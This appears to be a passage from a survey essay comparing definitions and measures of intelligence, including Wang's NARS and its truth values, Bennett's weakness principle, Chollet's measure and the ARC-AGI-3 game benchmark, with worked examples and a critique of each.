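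Wang uses "adapt" to mean that a system uses its past experience to predict the future and to divide its limited resources among its tasks. The change must happen within the system's own lifetime, so he excludes the evolution of a species, which Weinbaum and Veitas considered the best example of general intelligence. An attempt to adapt counts as adaptation even if it fails. If the city reroutes its trams overnight, a newcomer who relies on what she learned last month will get lost, but she is still adapting.

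Wang treats intelligence as the opposite of a fixed ability, which we call instinct in animals and computation in machines. A fixed ability may work better than intelligence in an environment that hardly changes, where instinct is simpler and uses fewer resources. Neither helps in an environment that changes without any pattern. Intelligence is useful between these two extremes, where the environment changes with some pattern.

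Wang objects that AIXI has unlimited computing power, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best. Legg and Hutter had already argued that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows has a time limit, explicit or implicit. He has found a real gap in Υ. Its environments wait for each action, so a chess player loses nothing by thinking for a century. But he confuses an environment's law with its state, as Weinbaum and Veitas did, when he complains that actions in Legg and Hutter's scheme can change only the rewards, not the environment.

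### Truth as a summary of evidence

Wang built the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) on this definition. NARS stores beliefs as sentences and combines them by rules of inference, so Wang had to decide what it means for one of its sentences to be true. Logicians usually call a sentence true if it matches a fact in a model, which is a complete and consistent description of the relevant part of the world. In *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, Wang (2004) argues that this approach doesn't work for NARS because, although we may have such a model, the system doesn't, and any of its beliefs could later be overturned. He therefore defines truth by the system's own experience. In *A Show of Two Semantics*, Wang explains that a truth value then shows how close a sentence is to the evidence, rather than to an objective fact as on the usual view.

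Wang begins with an idealised system whose experience is a finite list of sentences such as "ravens are a kind of bird" and "birds are a kind of animal". A sentence is true for this system if it is on the list or follows from chaining listed sentences together, as "ravens are a kind of animal" does. Otherwise it is false. Real experience is incomplete and inconsistent, so Wang replaces true and false with degrees of support. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) proposes an extension of Wang's logic and still explains the logic in these two stages.

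The evidence for "ravens are black things" is of two kinds. Each raven the system knows counts for the sentence if it is black and against it if it isn't. Each general property of black things counts for it if ravens share the property and against it if they don't. An early version of the theory, in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (1993), used only the first kind in its simplest case. If w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence and w is the amount of all the evidence, the sentence has two numbers:

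frequency f = w⁺ / w

confidence c = w / (w + k)

The constant k is an amount of future evidence, and NARS normally uses k = 1.

Suppose the system knows eight ravens, seven of them black. It also knows two properties of black things, that they are visible and that they warm up in the sun, and ravens have both. Then w⁺ = 7 + 2 = 9 and w = 8 + 2 = 10, so f = 9/10 and c = 10/11, or about 0.91.

Confidence (c) measures how stable the frequency is when new evidence arrives, not the probability that the belief is correct. With 9 positive cases out of 10, the frequency is 0.9, and one more piece of evidence will move it either down to 9/11 or up to 10/11. The gap between these is 1/11, which equals 1 − c. With 900 positive cases out of 1,000, the frequency is again 0.9, but the confidence is 0.999, and one more white raven lowers the frequency only to 0.899. Every real system has finite evidence,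 so its confidence never reaches 1. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book on the ideas behind NARS, therefore describes absolute truth as only a limit that beliefs can approach.

The rules of inference have to be consistent with these numbers. If the system is certain that ravens are birds and that ravens are black, it may conclude by induction that birds are black, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 1/2. Wang reads this conclusion as a report that the one relevant case so far was positive, which makes it less rash than it looks.

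Wang's treatment of evidence also gives a different answer to the raven paradox from Rathmanner and Hutter's. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that a white sock supports "all ravens are black" by a minute amount. For Wang, "ravens are black" and "things that aren't black aren't ravens" have the same negative evidence, which is ravens of other colours, but different positive evidence. A white sock supports the second sentence and has no direct bearing on the first. In standard logic the two sentences are equivalent because only counterexamples affect their truth. In Wang's logic positive evidence counts too, so they aren't equivalent, and users of NARS have to give up an equivalence that most logicians would like to keep.

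### Subjective but not arbitrary

Two newcomers ride tram 4 and note whether it is on time. One travels at noon and finds it punctual on 9 mornings out of 10, so to speak, since she gets up late. The other travels at rush hour and finds it punctual 6 times out of 30. Their frequencies are 0.9 and 0.2, and by Wang's definition each has the correct truth value for "tram 4 is punctual". If they compare notes, NARS's revision rule adds up their evidence. The result is 15 out of 40, a frequency of 0.375 with a confidence of 40/41. (The rule requires that the two bodies of evidence be separate, or the same mornings would count twice.)

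Wang calls truth in this sense "subjective, but not arbitrary". He says the world exists independently of us and is the origin of all our knowledge, but a system can't compare its beliefs with reality directly, so it can find an error only when later experience conflicts with an earlier belief. When several systems share what they have seen, their beliefs become objective, by which Wang means common or unbiased, not "observer-independent". If everyone who rides tram 4 rides it at rush hour, the whole city can agree on a figure that is wrong for noon.

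Wang keeps one part of the observer-independence assumption, since trams, for example, run the same way whoever is watching. He gives up another part, that a belief is true or false regardless of anyone's evidence. He makes an exception for mathematics. Although Goldbach's conjecture has passed every test so far, he says that we don't know its truth value.

An empirical truth value is less subjective than it sounds, because anyone with a complete log of what the first newcomer saw could check that 0.9 is the right summary. NARS itself may get the value wrong, because its working beliefs usually rest on only part of its experience. It lacks the memory to keep everything and the time to consult all it has kept.

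The experience assumption still holds for beliefs. Wang allows that the grammar, inference rules and control routines of NARS are mostly built in, while its beliefs, goals and skills come mostly from experience and are always open to revision. This is close to Hume's position, with the rules of inference in place of custom. The frequency formula avoids one kind of prior. A newcomer who has never taken tram 7, and has no other evidence about it, has w = 0 for "tram 7 is terrible". Her confidence is zero and the frequency is undefined, so she can't be 99% sure of it as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent was. Whether she ever tries tram 7 depends on how she chooses her actions, which truth values alone don't determine.

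Wang thinks that Hume and, later, Karl Popper showed only that no inductive logic can have the usual kind of truth. He considers an inference valid if its conclusion correctly summarises the evidence in its premises, and future events can't refute a summary of past ones. But we also need to predict the future, and a summary isn't enough for that. Wang says that answers based on the past are better than arbitrary guesses "if the environment is relatively stable". This condition is the uniformity principle, which he doesn't try to prove. He says that a system can assume it but has no guarantee of it, not even a probabilistic one. His account clearly explains what it is to reason well from experience, but it doesn't answer Hume's question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past.

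### Comparing systems with different experience

In 2018 Monett and Lewis asked researchers and engineers about nine definitions of intelligence. Wang's won the widest support, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence*. That January 2026 paper, which looks for a definition that can compare people with machines, still finds Wang's unsatisfactory.

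Some object that adaptation is too broad a criterion for intelligence. Tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, some viruses infect several species, and jumping spiders change their hunting movements to suit their prey, yet we credit them with little or no intelligence. Wang can answer most of this objection. He would call a tardigrade's innate toughness instinct, along with the part of bird migration that a bird doesn't learn. Another objection, that adaptation concerns only the present and ignores planning, doesn't apply to his definition, in which a system adapts by using the past to predict the future.

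Measurement is a more serious difficulty. The paper argues that supporters of the adaptation view would have to add up a system's results over every environment to get one figure for its intelligence, and nobody can list every environment. Wang doesn't propose such a sum. He says that one system is more intelligent than another if it can acquire knowledge in more forms, reorganise it in more complicated ways or adapt more efficiently, and that a fixed set of problems won't necessarily reveal this. A program trained for an IQ test may be unable to learn anything else. *A General Theory of Intelligence* applies the same idea to aliens, arguing that we should check whether they can adapt to a novel environment and ignore how well they do what they already do.

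Suppose we want to compare the intelligence of two robots, one that has spent a year in a quiet archive and one that has spent a year in a busy market. We can't learn much from their present skills, because the market robot may have learned more simply by having more to learn from. If we put both in a hospital to see which copes first, the market robot might do so only because it already knows how to move through a crowd. With software, we can erase both memories and give the two systems identical experience from the start, but we can't do that with people.

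Even then we would have to choose the experience, and the archive robot's design may be better suited to archives. *On the universal definition of intelligence* suggests an outcome test in which a person and a machine learn to recognise faces in Japan and then try it in the United States, the Netherlands or Kenya. This is a reasonable test of generalisation, but Wang defined adaptation by the attempt, and a system may draw the best possible conclusions from Japanese faces and still fail in Kenya. To judge the attempt, we need a standard for what the system should have concluded from its experience. NARS's rules provide one, but NARS and a system built on probability theory would each fail by the other's rules.

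Wang can therefore compare two systems when one is better in all three respects, or when the same designer's rules are a fair standard for both. He has no general way to trade one respect against another. The constant k causes much less trouble than a reference machine does. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowers the confidence from ten cases from 0.91 to 0.5, but for any k, a belief that rests on more counted cases has higher confidence. The main difficulty is that confidence describes how much evidence a system has, and a very intelligent system may have seen very little.

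### Software, interpreter and world

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects to the idea of an intelligent program. Let f₁ be the software, f₂ the interpreter that runs it, such as a computer or a robot body, and f₃ the world in which it succeeds or fails. The result is

f₃(f₂(f₁))

Changing f₂ can change the result even if f₁ stays the same. Suppose a program prints a 1, one robot turns left when it reads a 1, and another turns right. If only a left turn earns a reward, the program earns it in the first robot but not in the second. Bennett concludes that any claim about how well f₁ performs by itself is subjective, because it depends on an f₂ that the claim leaves out.

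Bennett calls the mistake computational dualism. Descartes thought mind and body were separate substances that interact through the pineal gland, and Bennett thinks AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine. For Bennett, software is only a configuration of hardware. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, a survey of the field, Bennett (2025) adds that f₃ includes whoever decides whether the system has done its job. He thinks Wang's definition at least leaves room to avoid dualism, because it concerns a whole system with limited resources.

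The point about programs is correct, and it matters to anyone who ranks programs without specifying what they run on. It applies less well to Υ, because Legg and Hutter score policies, not programs, and a policy already corresponds to f₂(f₁). The same program in the other robot produces a different policy with its own score. Υ is relative to the evaluator's reference machine, which is not part of any robot. Bennett cites Leike and Hutter's results as evidence, but those results concern that machine and the one used to define AIXI's prior. Bennett says that his functions are an informal analogy, but the analogy conflates a body that carries out instructions with a convention for assigning weights.

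### Tasks and weak rules

Bennett's alternative starts with the possible states of the environment and doesn't separate an agent from them. A fact is anything that holds in some states and not others, so he represents it by the set of states where it holds. A particular body can register or bring about only some facts, and these form its vocabulary. In an earlier version, *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022), the vocabulary is the system's circuitry, including its sensors, memory and the parts that move it.

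A simple machine might have a vocabulary of six facts in three opposed pairs: weekday or weekend, term or holidays, go to the tram stop or stay at home. A statement is any combination of facts that can all be true together. For each pair, it can include one fact, the other, or neither, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 statements, counting the empty one. A task consists of inputs, which are incomplete statements, and a list of the correct ways to complete them. A rule is also a statement, and it permits only the completions that contain it. A rule is correct for a task if it permits exactly the correct completions.

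The machine has to catch a tram and has two examples to learn from. On a weekday in term, the correct completions are those that include going to the stop. On a weekend in the holidays, no tram runs, so no completion is correct. "Go" is a bad rule because it also sends the machine out on the holiday weekend. Three rules fit both examples: "weekday, go", "term, go" and "weekday, term, go".

Bennett tells the machine to choose the weakest rule that fits. A rule's weakness is the number of statements that contain it. "Weekday, go" is contained in three: itself, itself with "term" and itself with "holidays". "Term, go" is also contained in three, and "weekday, term, go" only in itself. The machine should therefore pick one of the first two, which still permit it to go in some cases it hasn't met. Bennett summarizes the principle as saying that explanations should be no more specific than necessary.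 He prefers it to Occam's razor because a rule's length depends on how someone writes it, while its weakness depends on what it allows. The shortest rule is often also the weakest, as it is here, but it doesn't have to be.

His argument for weakness assumes that all tasks in a vocabulary are equally likely, since anything else would mean that the environment "prefers" some goals. In the 2022 paper he then derives the probability that a rule which fits the examples will also fit a larger task. If the new inputs have |A| possible completions and the rule permits |B| of them, the probability is

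2^|B| / 2^|A|

so a weaker rule has a better chance. Suppose the new input is a weekday in the holidays. It has three possible completions (go, stay, or neither specified), and there are 2³ = 8 ways to mark each of them as correct or incorrect. "Weekday, go" permits one of the three, so the formula gives it 2/8. "Weekday, term, go" permits none and gets 1/8.

The weaker rule's advantage disappears if we count cases by Bennett's definition, under which a correct rule must permit exactly the correct completions. "Weekday, go" does so in one of the eight cases, when only going is correct. "Weekday, term, go" also does so in one, when nothing is correct because no tram runs. The formula credits the weaker rule with this second case too, because it counts every task whose correct completions a rule permits, even if the rule also permits incorrect ones. There, the weaker rule permits going to the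 stop although no tram runs. The same is true for any set of new inputs, since each rule matches only one way of marking their completions correct or incorrect. With all tasks equally likely, the examples don't favour weak rules over strong ones, just as a hundred mornings with a tram gave no evidence about the next when every sequence had equal weight. To prefer the weaker rule, we have to expect that what worked on the examples will work elsewhere.

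### The binary-arithmetic experiment

That expectation may well be reasonable for many tasks, and Bennett has some experimental support for it. In experiments with binary arithmetic, he compared the generalisation rates of hypotheses chosen by weakness alone and by simplicity alone. In his framework, a hypothesis generalises if it fits a set of examples and is also correct for the larger task they come from, so memorising a few sums isn't enough. The 2025 survey reports that weakness gave a "110-500% improvement" in this rate over simplicity.

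Taken literally, an improvement of 110% to 500% means that the weakest hypotheses generalised 2.1 to 6 times as often as the simplest ones. If the percentages instead give the first rate as a percentage of the second, the range is 1.1 to 5 times, and the advantage is small at the lower end.

A preference for rules that extend to new cases works well in arithmetic, because the rule for adding two numbers is the same whatever the numbers are. The result is evidence that weakness is a good guide in domains like arithmetic. It can't show that weakness is best when all tasks are equally likely, because arithmetic is very unusual among all the ways of assigning outputs to inputs. Bennett's own argument that length is a matter of form also implies that the size of the gap depends on the language in which he measured simplicity. The simplest hypotheses might have done considerably better in a language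 with short names for arithmetic operations.

### Does the vocabulary bring the choice back?

"Weekday, go" and "term, go" are equally weak in the six-fact vocabulary. They differ on weekdays in the holidays, so the machine needs some way to choose between them. Adding one more fact to the vocabulary, either "Monday", which can be true only on a weekday, or "exam week", which can be true only in term, changes neither the examples nor the trams.

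| Rule | Six facts | With "Monday" added | With "exam week" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, go | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Term, go | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Weekday, term, go | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A machine that can register Mondays should go to the stop on weekdays, and one that can register exam weeks should go during term, though neither fact is relevant to the examples. Adding "Monday" to the vocabulary makes the weekday rule weaker only by creating more statements that contain "weekday". The vocabulary has the same effect here as the reference machine had on Solomonoff's predictor.

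Bennett accepts part of this. He claims that weakness is optimal "in the context of a fixed abstraction layer", his term for the part of the environment that a vocabulary describes. He can also reply that the body fixes the vocabulary, since we can open a robot and find out whether it has a calendar. If he is right, his measure is relative to something physical, and two engineers who inspect the same robot ought to agree. That would be a real improvement on a reference machine, which nobody chooses by looking inside the agent.

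But the engineers also have to decide which facts about the robot belong in the vocabulary. Its circuits have temperatures as well as voltages, and a designer who ignores the temperatures gets a different count from one who includes them. Bennett says that we can take any set of facts and define an abstraction layer. He avoids the choice when he defines the upper bound on intelligence, because he allows the vocabulary to include every fact. The bound then depends only on which states are possible, and he assumes that these don't depend on anyone's mind. He adds that no real system can reach the bound, because we can build only systems with finite vocabularies. He also infers that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than others have supposed, but we can't tell from an unreachable bound how far below it a dangerous machine would be.

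According to the 2025 survey, system A is more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, and others besides. This rule needs no weights, so evaluators who agree on what counts as a task, and on which tasks each system can complete, will agree on the result. However, each system can often complete tasks that the other can't, and then the rule ranks neither above the other. For example, a child can do thousands of things that Deep Blue couldn't, but she can't beat the world chess champion, as Deep Blue did. Nearly everyone would call the child more adaptable, but that judgment requires giving her thousands of tasks more weight than winning at chess.

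## Chollet's measure, which separates built-in knowledge from experience

Another reason to rank the child above Deep Blue is how each got its abilities. Engineers programmed Deep Blue to play chess, and it had no means of learning draughts, whereas the child started out knowing no chess and can learn almost any game. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) bases its definition on this difference. It defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for.

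### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet objects to measuring skill alone because a developer can make a program skilled without making it good at generalising. The developer can write the answers into the program, for example by typing a reply to every question she expects a chatbot to receive. She can also supply so much training data that the program has met something close to every situation. Chollet's example is a table that stores past situations and answers a new one by copying the response to the most similar one. With unlimited examples, such a table could master any video game while hardly generalising.

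When a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and she must have learned it with abilities she can also use for other things. The inference fails for a machine that acquired the skill some other way. Unlike Legg and Hutter, who disregarded how an agent produces its actions, Chollet places intelligence in the process that produces a skill, so in the chatbot's case the intelligence belongs to the engineer.

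He therefore divides a learner into an intelligent system and the "skill program" that it writes for each task. During training, the system receives situations and feedback and keeps rewriting the program. During evaluation, the program faces new situations without further help from the system, and its skill is its average score on them.

### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Let S be the shortest program that does a task well enough, and K(S) its length in bits on some reference machine. K(S | A) is the number of bits needed to describe S to someone who already has A. Chollet measures three things as fractions of K(S):

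- Priors (P) are the part of S that the untrained system A₀ already contains, so P = [K(S) − K(S | A₀)] / K(S).
- Experience (E) is the relevant information that training offers the system. At step t, the system is in state Aₜ and receives data dₜ, so E = Σ [K(S | Aₜ) − K(S | Aₜ, dₜ)] / K(S).
- Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the part of S that is missing even from A₀ and T together, where T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. So GD = K(S | T, A₀) / K(S).

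(Chollet's verbal definition of GD calls it the part that T and A₀ explain. His formula gives the part they leave unexplained, which is also what the rest of his argument needs.)

The intelligence of a system is then

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the required level of skill and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. The sum covers the courses of training C that bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p(C), so a system that learns a task only half the time loses credit.

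GD can be above zero only if the simplest rule that fits past data isn't good enough for future data. Chollet imagines a program that has seen two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". A very short rule, that only points above zero are "true", fits both but fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. The example shows that the shortest rule can discard information that later matters. It doesn't show that storing data is generally better, because the short rule would have succeeded and the longer program failed if the new label had been "false".

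Suppose two delivery robots learn to work in a new district. After training, both deliver 95% of their parcels on time. Suppose also that S is 1,000 bits long, both robots always reach the required skill, and ω · θ is 1. The local robot left the factory with 600 of the 1,000 bits and the newcomer with 100, and training supplied the rest.

| | Local robot | Newcomer robot |
|---|---|---|
| Priors (P) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
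| Experience (E) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The robots are equally skilled, but the newcomer robot is three times as intelligent by this measure. It had to find 300 bits that were neither built in nor part of the simplest rule for its training deliveries, while the local robot had to find only 100.

Slow learning also lowers the score. If the newcomer robot had learned little from each delivery and needed the same information many times, its experience might have been 2.9 instead of 0.9. Its score would then be 0.3/3.0 = 0.1, the same as the local robot's. Repetition doesn't lower a fast learner's score, because data that contain nothing new to the learner add nothing to E.

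A robot built with all 1,000 bits would score zero because it would have nothing left to generalise, whereas built-in skill counts fully towards Υ. Chollet thus includes the experience assumption in his definition of intelligence, but needing more experience to reach the same skill lowers the score.

### Problems with the formula

Chollet says that learning strategies are intelligence itself, and that only knowledge about the world should count as a prior. But P depends on the whole untrained system, including its learning procedure. If a robot's learning procedure assumes that streets form a connected network, that assumption shortens the description of S and raises P, just as a stored map would. Chollet concedes that the line between learning strategies and knowledge about the world is partly a matter of judgment.

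As Bennett points out, Chollet's definition derives from Legg and Hutter's and also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so choosing a different reference machine could change every number in the robots' table. Bennett also says that both definitions equate simplicity with generality. This criticism is less fair to Chollet, who introduced GD because the simplest rule may not generalise.

Since nobody can compute K, Chollet recommends comparing systems that can learn the same tasks and start with similar priors, to see which reaches a fixed level of skill with the least experience. This also avoids a problem with the formula, which can give a robot a higher score if its designer removes useful knowledge that the robot could learn anyway.

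Chollet's measure explicitly includes the evaluator's preferences, as ω and the choice of tasks. Chollet rejects a universal scale and says that, for now, human tasks are the only range we can meaningfully assess. He also doesn't claim that his definition is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

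### Core knowledge

To compare people and machines with similar priors, we need to know what people start with. Chollet uses a theory from developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which credits humans, and to a large extent other animals, with four groups of innate assumptions:

- Objects hold together, keep existing when out of sight and affect each other by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which pursue goals and do so efficiently.
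- Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and insides and outsides.

His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is designed to assume only versions of these. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. The solver works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second and applies the same change to a new grid. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. Others involve completing a symmetrical pattern, removing noise from a picture or finding the most common shape. The puzzles contain no words or learned symbols such as arrows, and quantities stay below about ten.

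Chollet rejects the idea that the mind begins as a blank slate, which he traces from Aristotle through John Locke to researchers who picture the mind as a randomly initialised neural network. He appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, which rule out a completely blank slate but don't establish how much a learner has to assume or what kind of assumptions it needs.

As evidence about people, Chollet compares two route-finding tasks. Given a few points on a map, people quickly find a route through all of them that is close to the shortest. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple procedure that always goes to the farthest remaining point. A general-purpose learner would have no obvious reason to find one task so much harder than the other, but an animal that evolved to find its way around would. Chollet thinks such priors are why we can learn quickly, though we acquire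 most of our knowledge and skills during our lives. He grants that psychologists haven't settled exactly what core knowledge includes, but recommends that developers of general AI build it in.

### AlphaZero and the case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect progress to come from giving agents far more experience. They argue that language models have nearly exhausted the best human data, and that imitation alone is unlikely to take a system beyond what humans know. An agent that acts and observes the results produces its own data, which improve as the agent does. For example, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

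They also describe an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by invoking spirits. One trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get beyond what it had been taught, each would have had to make predictions and test them. This is a good argument that an agent must be able to use experience to correct what it starts with, but it doesn't show that the agent would do better to start with less.

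Their historical example is AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, without being shown any human games. It discovered strategies new to human players and changed how people play.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that such programs start as blank slates. He pointed out that their designers had built in tree search, a procedure for looking ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero also started with the rules of each game. Bennett similarly describes its predecessor AlphaGo as a hybrid, in which search explored sequences of moves and neural networks estimated how likely each sequence was to lead to a win.

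As Marcus says, AlphaZero wasn't a blank slate, but tree search works for many games, and AlphaZero learned its openings and how to evaluate positions from play. DeepMind's later program MuZero kept the tree search but also learned the model of each game that it used for planning. These programs show that fairly general machinery can produce superhuman skill, given enough games.

By Chollet's measure, AlphaZero is still not very intelligent. It needed millions of training games and was tested on games of the same kind, so its generalisation difficulty was low. It could play so many because simulating chess takes little computation, whereas a newcomer to a city can't repeat her first month there a million times. Silver and Sutton concede that agents of this type never moved from simulations with clear rewards to open-ended reality, but they think that agents with long streams of real experience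 will.

The two sides partly answer different questions, since an agent can be very capable without having learned efficiently. But they disagree about what experience can replace. If Silver and Sutton are right, an agent with general learning machinery could acquire the equivalent of core knowledge from enough experience, and would then learn new tasks as quickly as a person. Chollet's recommendation makes sense only if built-in core knowledge gives an advantage that more experience doesn't erase.

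Researchers could test this by training two agents that differ only in whether they start with core knowledge. As the agents gain experience, the researchers would measure how many steps each needs to learn an unfamiliar task. Whether the gap between them eventually closes would show whether experience can replace core knowledge. The test would also need tasks that no simulator covers, because AlphaZero has already settled the question for unlimited practice.

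### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since turned his puzzles into games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published in March, describes 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

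The designers relied on core knowledge and avoided letters, numerals, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes succeeds, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

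*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests. This kind of goal-setting is weaker than forming problems in the sense Weinbaum and Veitas had in mind, because each game's designer fixes the winning condition and the player only has to discover it.

A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a typical person who finished the level. The ratio of the person's actions to the model's is squared, so a model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, with each level weighted by its number. In a game with five levels, a model that matches human efficiency on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

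Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level at first sight. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all.

At release the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system in an earlier preview, a neural network that used reinforcement learning, reached 12.58%. This fits Silver and Sutton's view, though the preview result isn't directly comparable with the later scores.

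The latest like-for-like figure is from September 2026, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software that presents the games to every company's model in the same way. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, though how much of that software belongs to the agent is a separate question. The March tests also let a model carry its own text from one turn to the next, so changes in the set-up probably explain little of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

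### What the rise in scores shows

Astra can't have memorised the private games if they stayed private. To win one, it had to discover the rules and the goal while playing, so it learned from experience within each game. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they could solve the games. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This result came within six months of the March scores, so those scores weren't proof that such models couldn't learn an unfamiliar environment.

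The score doesn't measure how much knowledge Astra started with, because it counts only the actions taken in the games. A test of this kind would rank the two delivery robots in the opposite order to Chollet's formula. The local robot needed less experience in the district, 0.4 compared with 0.9 for the other robot, because the factory had built more of the answer into it.

A developer can supply a model with relevant knowledge without seeing the private games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model could invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, by accident or by design. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's code for colours, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers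 made the private games differ from the public ones, so such practice helps less, but it still helps.

Outsiders don't know what Astra trained on. It may have become a better learner in general, or it may have practised on thousands of similar games, in which case much of what looks like quick learning is prior knowledge. Nobody could calculate P exactly, even with Astra's full training record.

The score also depends on how much the model reasons. With the Standard harness, the same model scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum but, oddly, 35.2% with no reasoning. Extra reasoning adds no information from the game, and Chollet's formula doesn't count it, because K measures a program's length, not its running time. He suggests that other versions of the definition could take computation into account. Astra's best Standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each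 of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the games and found that they, too, drew on prior knowledge as they explored and revised their ideas. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible. People had needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the original games, but they did not in the text versions. This suggests that their advantage came partly from visual and spatial skill, although the comparison covered only five games and some of the puzzles couldn't be translated exactly.

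We could learn more from games that break the rules of core knowledge. In one, an object might vanish whenever something passed in front of it, or move when the player pushed a different object across the grid. People would presumably need more actions than usual, since their expectations would mislead them. If the number of actions a model needed rose as much as theirs did, that would be evidence that its efficiency on the ordinary games also came from expecting objects to behave normally, whether that expectation came from its designers or its training.

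## Learning the goal from a reward signal

A model playing ARC-AGI-3 starts with the goal of winning but must discover what counts as a win. An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework starts with even less, because it receives no instructions in words. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent, but that would limit each agent to one goal. They also considered explaining the goal in words, but even dogs understand such explanations poorly. They instead adopted the method of animal trainers, using a reward channel to signal how good the agent's current situation is.

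The agent's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it always maximises reward, but flexible in the broad sense that anything may cause the reward. Similarly, a dog in training always wants the treat, but the trainer decides whether it gets one for sitting or for fetching the newspaper. The rule that connects situations with rewards is part of the environment, so the agent has to learn from experience what it should do, just as it learns how the rest of the environment behaves. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as an agent that doesn't know its reward function at the start and considers every computable one as a hypothesis.

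Legg and Hutter admit that scores become harder to interpret because an agent has to find out what the task is while trying to solve it. If the Two Coins Game paid for wrong guesses instead of right ones, a player who always guessed two would win three quarters of the rounds with fair coins. A player who understands coins perfectly but expects payment for right guesses would start by guessing one and win only half. Someone who knows nothing about coins but happens to start with two would do better, so we can't tell from their early scores which player understands coins.

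### Which goals a reward can express

Rewards can convey every goal only if a reward function can express every goal. Sutton proposed in 2004 that it can, with his reward hypothesis that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They treat a goal as a preference among histories and among gambles whose outcomes are histories. They count one policy as better than another if, from some point on, it leads to gambles that rank higher under that preference.

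Four of their conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
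- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference that meets all four has a utility function u, which gives each history a number so that better gambles have a higher expected u. The reward at each step can then be the change in u. This reward may depend on the whole history, though, and Bowling and colleagues wanted one that depends only on the latest step. For that, the preference must also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write s·A for a history that begins with step s and continues as A. The axiom requires s·A to be better than s·B by γ(s) times as much as A is better than B, where γ(s) is a number from 0 to 1. If γ(s) is 1 for a ten-minute wait, for example, a woman who is equally likely to face a concert or the dentist doesn't mind which of the two the wait would delay. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five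 axioms hold if and only if utility has the form

u(s·h) = r(s) + γ(s) u(h)

where r(s) is the reward for step s and h is the rest of the history.

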